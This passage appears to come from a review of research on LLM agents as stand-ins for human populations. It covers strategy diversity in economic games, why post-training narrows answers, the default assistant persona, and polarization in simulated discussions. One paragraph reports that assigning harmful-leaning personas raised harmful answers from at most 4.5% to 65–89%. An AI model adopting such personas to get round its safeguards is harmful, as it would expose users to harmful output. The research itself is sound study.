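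Pham and colleagues measured five features of each person's play, including how often they chose Unsafe and how strongly they copied their opponent, and used these to sort the people into four types. They then assigned each player from nine models to the nearest type. The effective number of types in the table below uses the same formula as the effective number of options in the persona experiments.

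| Population | Cautious starter | Aggressive starter | Catch-up player | Persister | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.0% | 49.9% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 51.7% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 11.7% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.3% | 72.5% | 24.2% | 0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 14.2% | 59.2% | 26.7% | 0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7% | 78.3% | 20.0% | 0% | 1.5 |
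| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 76.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.5% | 20.8% | 1.7% | 0% | 1.6 |

Nearly all of GPT-5-nano's players were cautious starters. The Gemini models had almost none, although 39% of people were of that type.

Some of the variety in the table comes from pooling races with different risks. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. There were three risk levels, so its split of one-third to two-thirds may mean that all its players at any one level followed the same strategy. People differed widely from each other at every level.

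GPT-5.4-nano matched people in both its average and its effective number of types, but its players still behaved differently. Pham and colleagues also grouped players by their exact moves and positions in the first five rounds. People appeared in all eleven groups, while 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's players fitted none of them. In their statistical models for predicting a player's next move, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

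The exact shares in the table are uncertain because the four types overlap and each model supplied only 60 to 120 players. The pairing also favors variety among people, because they faced and reacted to different kinds of opponents, while each model faced only a copy of itself.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game, so some apparent strategies may be mistakes. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2024) earlier reported that some larger models seemed to misunderstand even a simple game about requesting money.

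### Assigned and measured attitudes to risk

Before the race, the human players chose among six gambles, which gave each player a score for willingness to take risks. This score had almost no correlation with later Unsafe play (−0.015). Average Unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% across the six scores.

Pham and colleagues adapted the six levels into personas for the models. Moving from the most cautious persona to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and 98.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The increases for five other models fell between these two.

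A risk persona is an instruction in every prompt during the race, so the increase among models mostly measures how far they follow it. The human score instead records a choice in an earlier task, and people were free to play the race however they liked. These results therefore do not mean that models have stronger risk preferences than people. The effect of a persona can also be abrupt. When GPT-5.4-nano's agents were leading in races with three to five players, they chose Unsafe 3% of the time with the two most cautious personas, 96% with the two middle ones, and 99% with the two most daring ones.

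A researcher could mix these personas to get a wide spread of Unsafe play. However, the spread would come from a trait that barely predicts how often people choose Unsafe, and it would leave out the large differences between people with the same score on it. A person's score may still be related to their pattern of play, since scores differed between the groups that Pham and colleagues formed from exact moves.

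Models can also have a consistent attitude to risk without any persona. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, prioritizing patients and investing money. Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and Sun and colleagues sorted their decisions into five categories from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). They then fitted a curve E(x) for the expected decision at each level of perceived danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The measure of risk attitude is the area under this curve:

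A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx.

It separates participants who see little danger from those who see the danger and accept it.

Five of the six models kept the same order of aggressiveness from task to task. The exception, xAI's Grok 4, was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. People ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models varied much less. Part of that difference is expected, since six models will usually cover a smaller range than 100 people.

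In a population built from a single model, how consistently that model chooses matters more. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 perceived similar levels of danger, it made the same choice 99.7% of the time on average. Its copies would therefore have nearly the same attitude to risk.

### Human averages without human individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which hundreds of people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbors in a network. In each round, a player chose either to cooperate or to defect with all of their neighbors. Two neighbors earned 7 points each if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing.

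The simulation used the same networks. In one, 625 players sat on a grid with four neighbors each. In the other, 604 players had between 2 and 16 neighbors. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine open models and continued with Meta's Llama 4 because its overall level of cooperation was closest to the human one. The averages therefore match partly because of how they chose the model, and the other eight behaved quite differently.

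Cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then leveled off, as it had among people. On the grid, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds and the agents in 29.1%. But individual cooperation rates varied much less among the agents, with a standard deviation of 0.069, compared with 0.170 among people.

Some spread would appear even if all agents were identical. If each agent cooperates with probability p in each of T independent rounds, chance alone produces a standard deviation of

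√(p(1 − p) / T).

With p = 0.291 and 50 rounds, for example, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.064. In a game of about that length, luck could therefore produce about as much spread as the agents show, but the human spread is far larger.

The agents' spread was closer to people's on the network with unequal numbers of neighbors, where the standard deviation was 0.148 among agents and 0.158 among people. Agents there faced more varied situations, which probably led the same model to behave in more varied ways. When the experimenters reshuffled the neighbors every round, the agents' standard deviation fell to 0.089 on that network and 0.047 on the grid, while people's was 0.209 on both.

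Agents also responded to their neighbors differently than people did. People cooperated more when more of their neighbors had cooperated, and their response depended on their own previous move. Agents' cooperation often changed more sharply with the number of cooperating neighbors. On the grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbors cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. Short backstories that made the agent a student or gave it a gender did not change the results, and neither did random temperatures.

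Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues then replaced 20% of the agents with players that chose each move by a fair coin flip. Some participants in the human experiment may have played at random, so this was a plausible way to make the group more realistic. The simulation then matched the human results better in several respects. On the uneven network, the correlation between the simulated and human cooperation levels over time rose from 0.62 to 0.74. On the reshuffled grid, the average gap between the two distributions of individual cooperation rates shrank from 0.136 to 0.095. But on the fixed uneven network, that gap grew slightly, from 0.091 to 0.095.

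Random players cannot fully restore the human spread. They cooperate about 50% of the time, while the other agents on the grid cooperate about 29%. If the other agents do not change their behavior, mixing the two groups raises the standard deviation from 0.069 to about 0.11, still well below the human value of 0.170. The mixture also forms two clusters instead of the continuous range found in people. On the grid, the typical error in how likely agents were to cooperate again after cooperating fell from 0.40 but was still 0.26, so the agents still followed different rules from people.

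LLM agents can also match people's average contribution in a public goods game while treating other players differently. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compares models with earlier human data from a game in which players could join a group whose members reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the human average of 18.3. But people punished others 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. A test population of these agents may therefore have few members who punish free riders.

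LLM agents can also fail to reproduce how human cooperation changes over time. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a ten-round public goods game with Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 models, varying their size, temperature and other settings. Higher temperatures and larger models widened the spread of first-round contributions. But human contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Varying the settings did not produce the reactions that make human cooperation decline.

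### Populations without free riders

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) looked for behavioral types in a pilot with 540 agents. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro, had no personas, and played in groups of four. Each agent could request 0 to 36 units from a shared stock in each of eight periods.

In the first version, the requested units had no later effect. In the second, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units, lost 20 per period, and dropped out if the reserve reached zero. To last all eight periods, an agent had to request an average of at least (8 × 20 − 50) / 8 = 13.75 units. The third version left out the explanation of what happened to the requested units.

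After the game, the surviving agents stated how much they would request at each of ten levels of the others' average request, much as the Zurich students had done for contributions. In the first version, 92% of Claude agents, 100% of Llama agents and 95% of Nova agents belonged to one cooperative type, which requests less when others request more. When survival was at stake, that share fell to 51% for Nova but was 96% for Claude and still 100% for Llama. No agent in any version was a free rider, meaning one that requests the maximum whatever the others do. About 30% of the Zurich students were free riders.

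The comparison with people is much weaker than it appears from these figures, because the pilot's environment contained no real dilemma. The software granted every request in full, and the stock refilled to 30 units even after it reached zero, so it could never run out for good. One agent's requests had no effect on another agent's outcome, so no agent could free-ride on the others. The human baseline also comes from the Zurich students, who played a different game. Downes and colleagues state both limitations and call the human comparison qualitative.

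The agent types don't match the human types neatly either. Downes and colleagues treat an agent that requests less when others request more as the counterpart of a human conditional cooperator, who gives less when others give less. An agent that requests more when others request more would be a closer counterpart, but at most 5% of agents did that when survival was not at stake. Most agents requested less to compensate, whereas the typical Zurich student did not compensate when others gave less.

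The pilot is better evidence of how agents respond to the way a prompt describes a situation. The prompt described a shared stock, and the agents held back as if it were scarce. In the version with reserves, between 22% and 32% of each model's agents went bankrupt by requesting too little, although larger requests would have harmed nobody. Downes and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict text have no stake in the outcome, but the pilot does not test that explanation against alternatives. Claude agents held back less in the last period of the version without consequences, when they requested an average of 17.7 units more than in the middle of the game.

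*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also found rigid cooperation, in a game that poses a real dilemma. Six copies of a model try to prevent a shared disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes fewer than 120 units in total, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

If everyone pays a fair share of 20 units, each player keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group only if 40(1 − p) < 20, or p > 50%.

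Four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive risk level. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was the most uniform: 99.7% of its players gave exactly 2 units in every round. Four of the five models also contributed when the risk was zero and the money could not help anyone. In an earlier human experiment with the same rules, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

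Uniform behavior did not always lead to success. Qwen3-235B agents usually gave 2 units per round until the last round, when almost all of them gave nothing. Their groups reached the target in only 2% of games, although they would have succeeded every time if each agent had repeated its previous contribution.

### Populations of defectors

Agents can be just as uniform in refusing to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and told each model to maximize its own points. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0, so defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

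When the models played each game only once, with no extra rules to encourage cooperation, the five modern ones almost always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in three of the games, but it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. Adding more of the modern models to a group would not have made its strategies more varied, because they all chose the same one.

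Defecting was also the correct way to follow the instruction the models received. The Zurich students faced a similar incentive, yet most of them were not free riders. Tewolde and colleagues did not collect human data, so their experiment does not measure exactly how much models and people differ, but it does show that models can behave uniformly without being cooperative.

Reasoning does not fully explain the defection. *Corrupted by Reasoning* links free riding in public goods games to models trained to reason at length, but in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, two modern models that ran without such reasoning also defected. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people in strategic games, lists differences in several directions. GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people did, while models in a number-guessing game chose closer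 to game theory's predictions than people did. In a simulated market, agents varied less than human traders.

The prompt can also reverse the direction of a result. Huynh and colleagues originally told players that the group "must" reach its target but gave them no individual goal. Switching to neutral wording changed contributions at zero risk only slightly. When they also told players that only their own final payoff mattered, average contributions at zero risk fell from 18.0 to 0.3 units for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 19.9 to 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but only from 39.8 to 36.7 for Grok 4.20.

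The same instruction had much less effect when there was some risk. At a risk of 10%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20 units each, although paying nothing would have left them with more on average. A player who strongly dislikes risk might make that choice. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from 7.7 units at 10% risk to the fair share (20.1 units) at 90%.

Changing the rules of a game can also change how a whole population behaves. Tewolde and colleagues let the same six models propose and accept binding contracts, under which players pay each other depending on their moves. The average result rose from 0.07 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models still had instructions to maximize their own points, but cooperating had become a way to do so.

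## Why do the agents come out alike?

The best-supported cause is post-training, which narrows the range of answers a model gives. It can also explain why simulated partisans agree too much within their party and too little across parties. But it isn't the only cause, since at least one model already leaned strongly toward cooperation before post-training.

Researchers have proposed three other causes: the earlier training on text, a default assistant character that shows through every persona, and a text predictor's lack of interests of its own. Several of these may operate at once, and all of them apply before the agents interact.

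### Predicting text

Wu and colleagues trace the "average persona" to the first stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to give high probability to text that people wrote. They argue that this rewards common expressions and suppresses marginal ones. They support the argument with citations but do not test it.

The training objective does not in fact reward exaggerating what is common. If a share pᵢ of writers continue a sentence with word i, and the model gives that word probability qᵢ, the average loss is

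L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

which is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Suppose 60% of writers say yes and 40% say no. A model that predicts 60/40 has a loss of 0.67. The loss rises to 0.84 for a prediction of 84/16 and to 1.85 for 99/1. An ideal predictor would therefore keep the minority answer at 40%.

Real models are not ideal, especially for groups that have left little text, and what people write is a poor sample of what they do. Training on text can therefore give agents the wrong mix of behavior and leave out types that writers seldom describe. But finished models' answers vary even less than the text does. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state and compared the answers with frequencies from about 900 million web documents. Both models' answers were far more concentrated on a few states than the documents were. The documents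 are only a stand-in for the models' training data, which the developers keep secret.

### How post-training sharpens answers

In a common form of post-training, raters compare answers, and developers fit a reward function r(x, y) that scores answer y to prompt x. They then adjust the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. If π_ref is the starting model and π the new one, they maximize

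E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL term is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new model's answers. It measures how far the model has moved, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible π is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimum because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times KL(π ‖ π*), and the second KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

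Two answers with the same reward keep their original ratio, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40. Sharpening requires a difference in reward, which can come from disagreement among raters. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn comparisons into rewards, exp(r_A − r_B) is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the starting model gave both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. An answer that 40% of raters preferred now appears less than 2% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case, in which the less preferred answer never appears, "preference collapse". It also shows that the KL penalty can pass on the starting model's bias.

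Zhang and colleagues add a second source of sharpening, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward contains a bonus for typical text:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x).

Here r_true is the real quality of the answer, and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the bonus into a power of the original probability:

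π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

Among equally good answers, only the power γ changes the relative probabilities. If γ is 4, a 60/40 split becomes 0.6⁴ to 0.4⁴, which is 0.130 to 0.026, or about 84/16. Running the starting model at a temperature of 0.25 would have the same effect on these answers.

The same arithmetic can produce the pattern in the political surveys. Suppose the starting model answers yes 60% of the time when it plays members of one party and 40% of the time for the other. With γ = 4, these rates become 84% and 16%. The gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 67, while each party becomes more uniform. If two groups instead start at 80% and 95%, both end above 99% and the difference between them nearly disappears. Sharpening can therefore exaggerate some differences between personas and erase others. It would cut a type with a 30%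 share to about 3%, making it rare but not absent.

Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when the researchers measured typicality with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model, and 0.65 when they used another base model.

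Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and typical text may be clearer. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment), while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average is only 0.0057 on the total. With β = 0.1, γ would be about 1.06, which barely changes a 60/40 split between two whole answers. The derivation shows the direction of the effect but does not establish that it is large enough to explain the narrowing in real models.

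### Models before and after post-training

Comparing a base model, which has had no post-training, with later versions gives more direct evidence. The developers of Tulu 3 published a version after each stage of post-training. *Verbalized Sampling* scores diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between answers to the same prompt. The score was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from raters' comparisons without a separate reward function. Much of the variety was still in the model, which scored about 15% when the prompt asked for several answers with their probabilities.

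Part of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate sample answers. Other findings about that stage are mixed. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. On one test, all the sampled answers to between 40% and 79% of the questions had essentially the same meaning after post-training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can be either less or more varied than the data they should match.

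The content of the post-training data matters too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's recurring stories about a lighthouse and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

The narrowing can be nearly total. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that call for an even choice among options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, the log-odds in favor of that option exceeded 14, or more than a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one.

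These experiments mostly compare repeated answers to one prompt, while a simulated society gives each agent a different persona. A base model can also score high on diversity because its answers drift off topic. Xiao and colleagues did test whole populations of personas, but all eight of their models were already post-trained, so their results cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

### Cooperation before post-training

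Researchers often attribute agents' excess cooperation to training for helpfulness. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found evidence against this explanation in Llama-3-8B. They gave the model a Prisoner's Dilemma and used a logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each layer into a provisional answer.

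In the post-trained model, the provisional answer favored defection through about the first three-quarters of the layers. It then swung to 95% cooperation, and the last layer lowered that to 39%. In the base model, cooperation rose to about 99% and stayed there. The base model therefore already had the tendency to cooperate, and post-training restrained it. The evidence covers one pair of models in one game, and the base model's figures come from an earlier set of prompts, so only the broad contrast is reliable.

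This experiment measures which move a model tends to choose, not how much a population varies. But if a model gives one move a probability of 99%, nearly all its copies will choose that move, so a population can be uniform without any post-training.

The preference depended on wording. Three larger post-trained models cooperated in every round when the moves were called Cooperate and Defect, even though the prompt told them to maximize their own payoff. When the game was described in neutral terms and the moves were renamed Circle and Square, they cooperated between 36% and 52% of the time, and their choices varied from run to run. A stable preference for generous outcomes would have persisted after the renaming. The result is more consistent with an association learned from text, though it does not show at which stage the larger models learned it.

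All four models are from older generations. When Tewolde and colleagues told modern models to maximize their points in a Prisoner's Dilemma, the models almost always defected, so not all LLM agents tend to cooperate.

### The default assistant

Post-training also teaches a model to play the character of a helpful assistant, and traces of that character may remain in every persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for that character inside three open models. Each model played 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and answered 240 questions under five wordings of each role. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over the answers to get a vector for each role, then found the directions in which these vectors differed most.

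The default assistant was almost at one end of the main direction, close to roles such as evaluator and consultant. It was nearer the middle on the next nine directions. The roles' positions along the main direction were similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92. A shared default may be one reason agents on different models give similar answers.

Some personas keep traits of the default assistant. When Qwen3-32B played an economist and was asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues shifted its internal activity away from the assistant persona, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. They ran this test on 50 roles that were already close to the assistant.

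The pull toward the default assistant seems to be weak. A strong pull would remove the characters that a safety test needs, such as the zealot and the narcissist, which are among the roles furthest from the assistant. When prompts assigned a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% without a persona. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant.

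The persona experiments also suggest that a pull toward one default character is not the main cause. Such a pull should shrink every difference between personas, yet Qwen3-32B greatly exaggerated the gap between agents with high and low levels of a trait. Extra role-play training should weaken the pull, but two comparisons by Xiao and colleagues show mixed effects. CoSER-Llama-8B and HER-32B covered less of the human range on the personality test than the models they were trained from, but used more of the answer options on the moral scenarios. The default character may therefore matter most where a persona gives no guidance on how to act.

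### Agents without interests

Downes and colleagues argue that LLM agents lack a reason to disagree. A model that predicts text takes no part in the interactions it describes and bears none of their consequences. The text usually shows what one person did and what followed, but not what the person would have gained by doing something else. The model can learn to describe free riding without ever having had anything to gain from it. On this account, the agents all follow the cooperative script because their interests don't conflict.

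Downes and colleagues cite the Llama-3-8B result as support because the excess cooperation appeared before post-training. The result is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that people mostly write approvingly about cooperation and the model learned that association.

In their pilot, Downes and colleagues added a reserve that agents needed to survive. This changed the agents' behavior but produced no free riders. When others requested little, Llama agents without a reserve said they would request 30 units or more, while those with a reserve said about 18, just above the average they needed to survive. The agents with a reserve may have been responding to having something at stake, or they may just have worked out the number from the prompt. Downes and colleagues did not test agents that see the same reserve but cannot go bankrupt, which would distinguish between these explanations.

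People free-ride in laboratory games even when the stakes are small. Downes and colleagues attribute this to the lifetime of competition and concern for reputation that participants bring with them. But the Zurich students all faced the same payoffs and still divided into types, so the variety must have come from differences between the students. Downes and colleagues accept that preferences, past learning and social position also matter. Many copies of a model trained on the same payoffs could all learn the same selfish strategy.

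### Tests that could separate the explanations

Some of the predictions below come from Downes and colleagues, and the others follow from the explanations themselves.

| Proposed cause | Base models with the same personas should be | What should bring free riders back |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | about as uniform as post-trained models | training text that better records what people do |
| Sharpening in post-training | more varied within groups, with smaller gaps between groups | weaker sharpening, or personas with selfish preferences |
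| Default assistant | more varied, with more unhelpful characters | steering agents away from the assistant |
| No interests | at least as cooperative as post-trained models | training on the payoffs of the agents' own choices |

Existing comparisons of base and post-trained models give conflicting results partly because they measure different things. Tulu 3 lost variety in its writing, while Llama-3-8B became less cooperative in a single decision. A better test would give the same personas to a base model and each of its later versions, then compare every population with people on surveys and games.

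Personas offer another way to tell the explanations apart. Agents with varied preferences should include some free riders if sharpening is the cause, but none if the cause is a lack of interests. The pilot could not test this, since its agents had no personas and faced no real dilemma. Downes and colleagues propose repeating the pilot with varied personas and a stock that can run out.

They also propose comparing three kinds of agent: ordinary models, models whose earnings carry over from round to round, and models trained on the results of their own choices. They predict that only the last kind will show the mix of free riders, conditional cooperators and punishers found among humans. A fair test would need to give some ordinary models prompts with conflicting goals. If those prompts alone produced the same mix, agents would not need interests of their own to behave differently from one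 another.

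## Do simulated societies understate polarization?

Simulated societies usually understate how much a population splits into two opposed camps with firm views. When LLM agents discuss a political question, most of their initial disagreement tends to disappear. But they often converge near an extreme instead of on a compromise, so the same simulation can exaggerate how readily a whole population moves to one side. Two camps survive in some setups, mainly when agents have strong loyalties or choose whom to listen to.

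### Three outcomes that share a name

Researchers use the word "polarization" for several outcomes, and common measures confuse them. Suppose each agent has a stance between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for). Let n be the average stance and c the average squared stance, which shows how firmly the agents hold their views. The variance, which shows how far apart they are, is then

variance = c − n².

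If the agents are polarized into two camps, half at −1 and half at +1, n is 0 and c is 1, so the variance is 1. If all agents are at +1, n and c are both 1 and the variance is 0. If all are neutral, n, c and the variance are all 0. Distinguishing these cases requires both variance and firmness (c), because unanimous extremists have the same variance as unanimous moderates and the same firmness as two hostile camps.

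Plain consensus means that all agents hold the same stance, whatever it is. In one-sided convergence, every agent that holds a view ends on the same side, though some may hold it more strongly than others. If half the agents end at +1 and half at +1/3, the variance of their stances is 0.11 and no agent holds the opposing view.

Agents can also agree with their neighbors while the network as a whole stays divided (*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, 2026). Agreement between neighbors is therefore weak evidence of agreement across the whole group.

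### How much of the division survives a discussion

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) started with evenly divided populations and measured how much division remained after ten rounds. Each population had 25 agents with roles such as nurse, accountant and retiree. Twelve started in favor, twelve against and one neutral. On each side, four held their view strongly, four moderately and four weakly. Thirteen agents also had an instruction to give more weight to information that supports their beliefs, as people do.

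Each population ran on one small open model (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B or Qwen2.5 7B). The agents discussed abortion, immigration, climate policy, or whether their country should move to the left. In the first round, each agent wrote two or three sentences defending its assigned stance. In every later round, it read its own previous text and its neighbors', then wrote again. A separate model placed each text on a seven-point scale. Its label matched a human annotator's for 62% of texts and was within one step for 93%.

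Fadel and colleagues used three networks. In the first, every agent read all the others. In the second, the agents sat on a ring with a few shortcuts and had six neighbors on average. In the third, the agents formed two blocks, and each agent had about seven neighbors, mostly in its own block. Each discussion was compared with a solo run that began with the same first-round texts, but in which each agent then saw only its own earlier writing. Three models, four topics and three random populations gave 36 solo runs and, across the three networks, 108 group runs.

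| Condition | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 10 | Average loss per run | Average distance from neutral, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% | 0.60 |
| Everyone connected | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% | 0.81 |
| Ring with shortcuts | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% | 0.74 |
| Two blocks | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% | 0.77 |

In 98 of 108 runs, the groups ended with less variance than the same agents did alone. Averaged over the three networks, variance fell by 0.46 in the groups and by 0.25 in the solo runs, so more than half of the loss would have occurred without any contact between agents. Nearly all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their stance, so part of the 44% may come from that change in the prompt.

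In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent with a view ended on the same side. In 21 of those runs, all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.78 in the last for agents in groups, but fell for agents alone.

Only two runs ended with two firm camps, which Fadel and colleagues defined as at least seven agents on each side with a moderate or strong view. They had assigned eight such agents to each side at the start, so losing just two from one side was enough for a run to fall below the threshold.

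A group of agents that merely averaged their views would not produce these results. In the classical DeGroot model of opinion change, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of the opinions around them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

With a balanced starting population, this leads to a stance near neutral. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) also found that LLM agents typically reach consensus and that their disagreement decays exponentially, but the agents settle on a different opinion from the one the DeGroot model predicts.

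The three models are small and several generations old. The design also did little to insulate two opposing camps from each other, because the two blocks were unrelated to the agents' opinions and most agents had neighbors on the opposing side. Three changes to the prompts slowed the loss of variance, but none prevented it.

### Large differences between newer models

Among newer models, some keep a population divided and others unite it. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) had ten agents discuss government subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent rated six statements, and the ratings gave a stance between −1 and +1. The figures below are standard deviations of the stances, averaged over a few runs. In the first three conditions, the agents started with mixed views and a standard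 deviation of 0.47. In the last, they had personas committed to one of two opposing sides.

| Model | Everyone hears everyone | Agents choose whom to hear | Group labels | Committed personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
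| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | – |

With committed personas, the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash populations stayed split into two camps. The supporters of subsidies in the GPT-4.1 population became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91. In the Claude Opus 5 population, only 60% of the agents stayed on their assigned side. Discussion caused the other agents to switch, since every agent on all five models stayed on its side when it answered the same questions alone for 20 rounds.

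When agents started with mixed views, the spread of those views also changed without any discussion, and the direction depended on the model. The standard deviation rose from 0.47 to 0.60 among isolated GPT-4.1 agents but fell to 0.14 among isolated Claude Opus 5 agents. Opus agents that talked to each other ended at 0.16, so discussion had almost no further effect. Claude Sonnet 5 agents that talked stayed 0.09 further apart than isolated ones.

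The group labels identified each agent's side and gave the agent's own group more influence. Only GPT-4.1's agents moved further apart under this treatment. No population on any model split into camps when agents started out neutral, so the researchers could maintain or widen a division only after introducing it themselves.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues ran each condition only three to five times and tested two economic issues. The models' ranking was similar on the second issue, a four-day working week (rank correlation 0.83). GPT-4.1, the oldest of the six models, preserved divisions best in three of the four conditions, so these results are no evidence that newer models preserve disagreement better.

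### A strong pull from friends, a weak push from opponents

Two camps can persist if agents move away from their opponents about as strongly as they move toward their friends. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in more than 10,000 simulated communities. Most had 32 agents, who exchanged messages for eight rounds about a mathematics problem or a political statement. For the political statements, the agents' personas came from profiles of real people. Some pairs of agents were friends and others were opponents, and each agent received messages from the two groups in separate inboxes. Each agent voted five times per round, and the average was taken as its stance.

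El and colleagues borrowed a formula from the physics of magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if agent i agrees with the statement and −1 if it disagrees. Let Jᵢⱼ be +1 for a friendly tie, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 for no tie, and let gᵢ be the agent's own leaning on the question. The total social pressure is

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ gᵢ sᵢ.

The pressure is low when agents agree with their friends, disagree with their opponents and follow their own leaning. The model assumes that agents tend to switch to whichever vote lowers it, with some randomness. To fit real behavior, El and colleagues had to give friends and opponents separate weights. An agent then agrees with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where

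h = a × (sum of friends' votes) + b × (sum of opponents' votes) + g.

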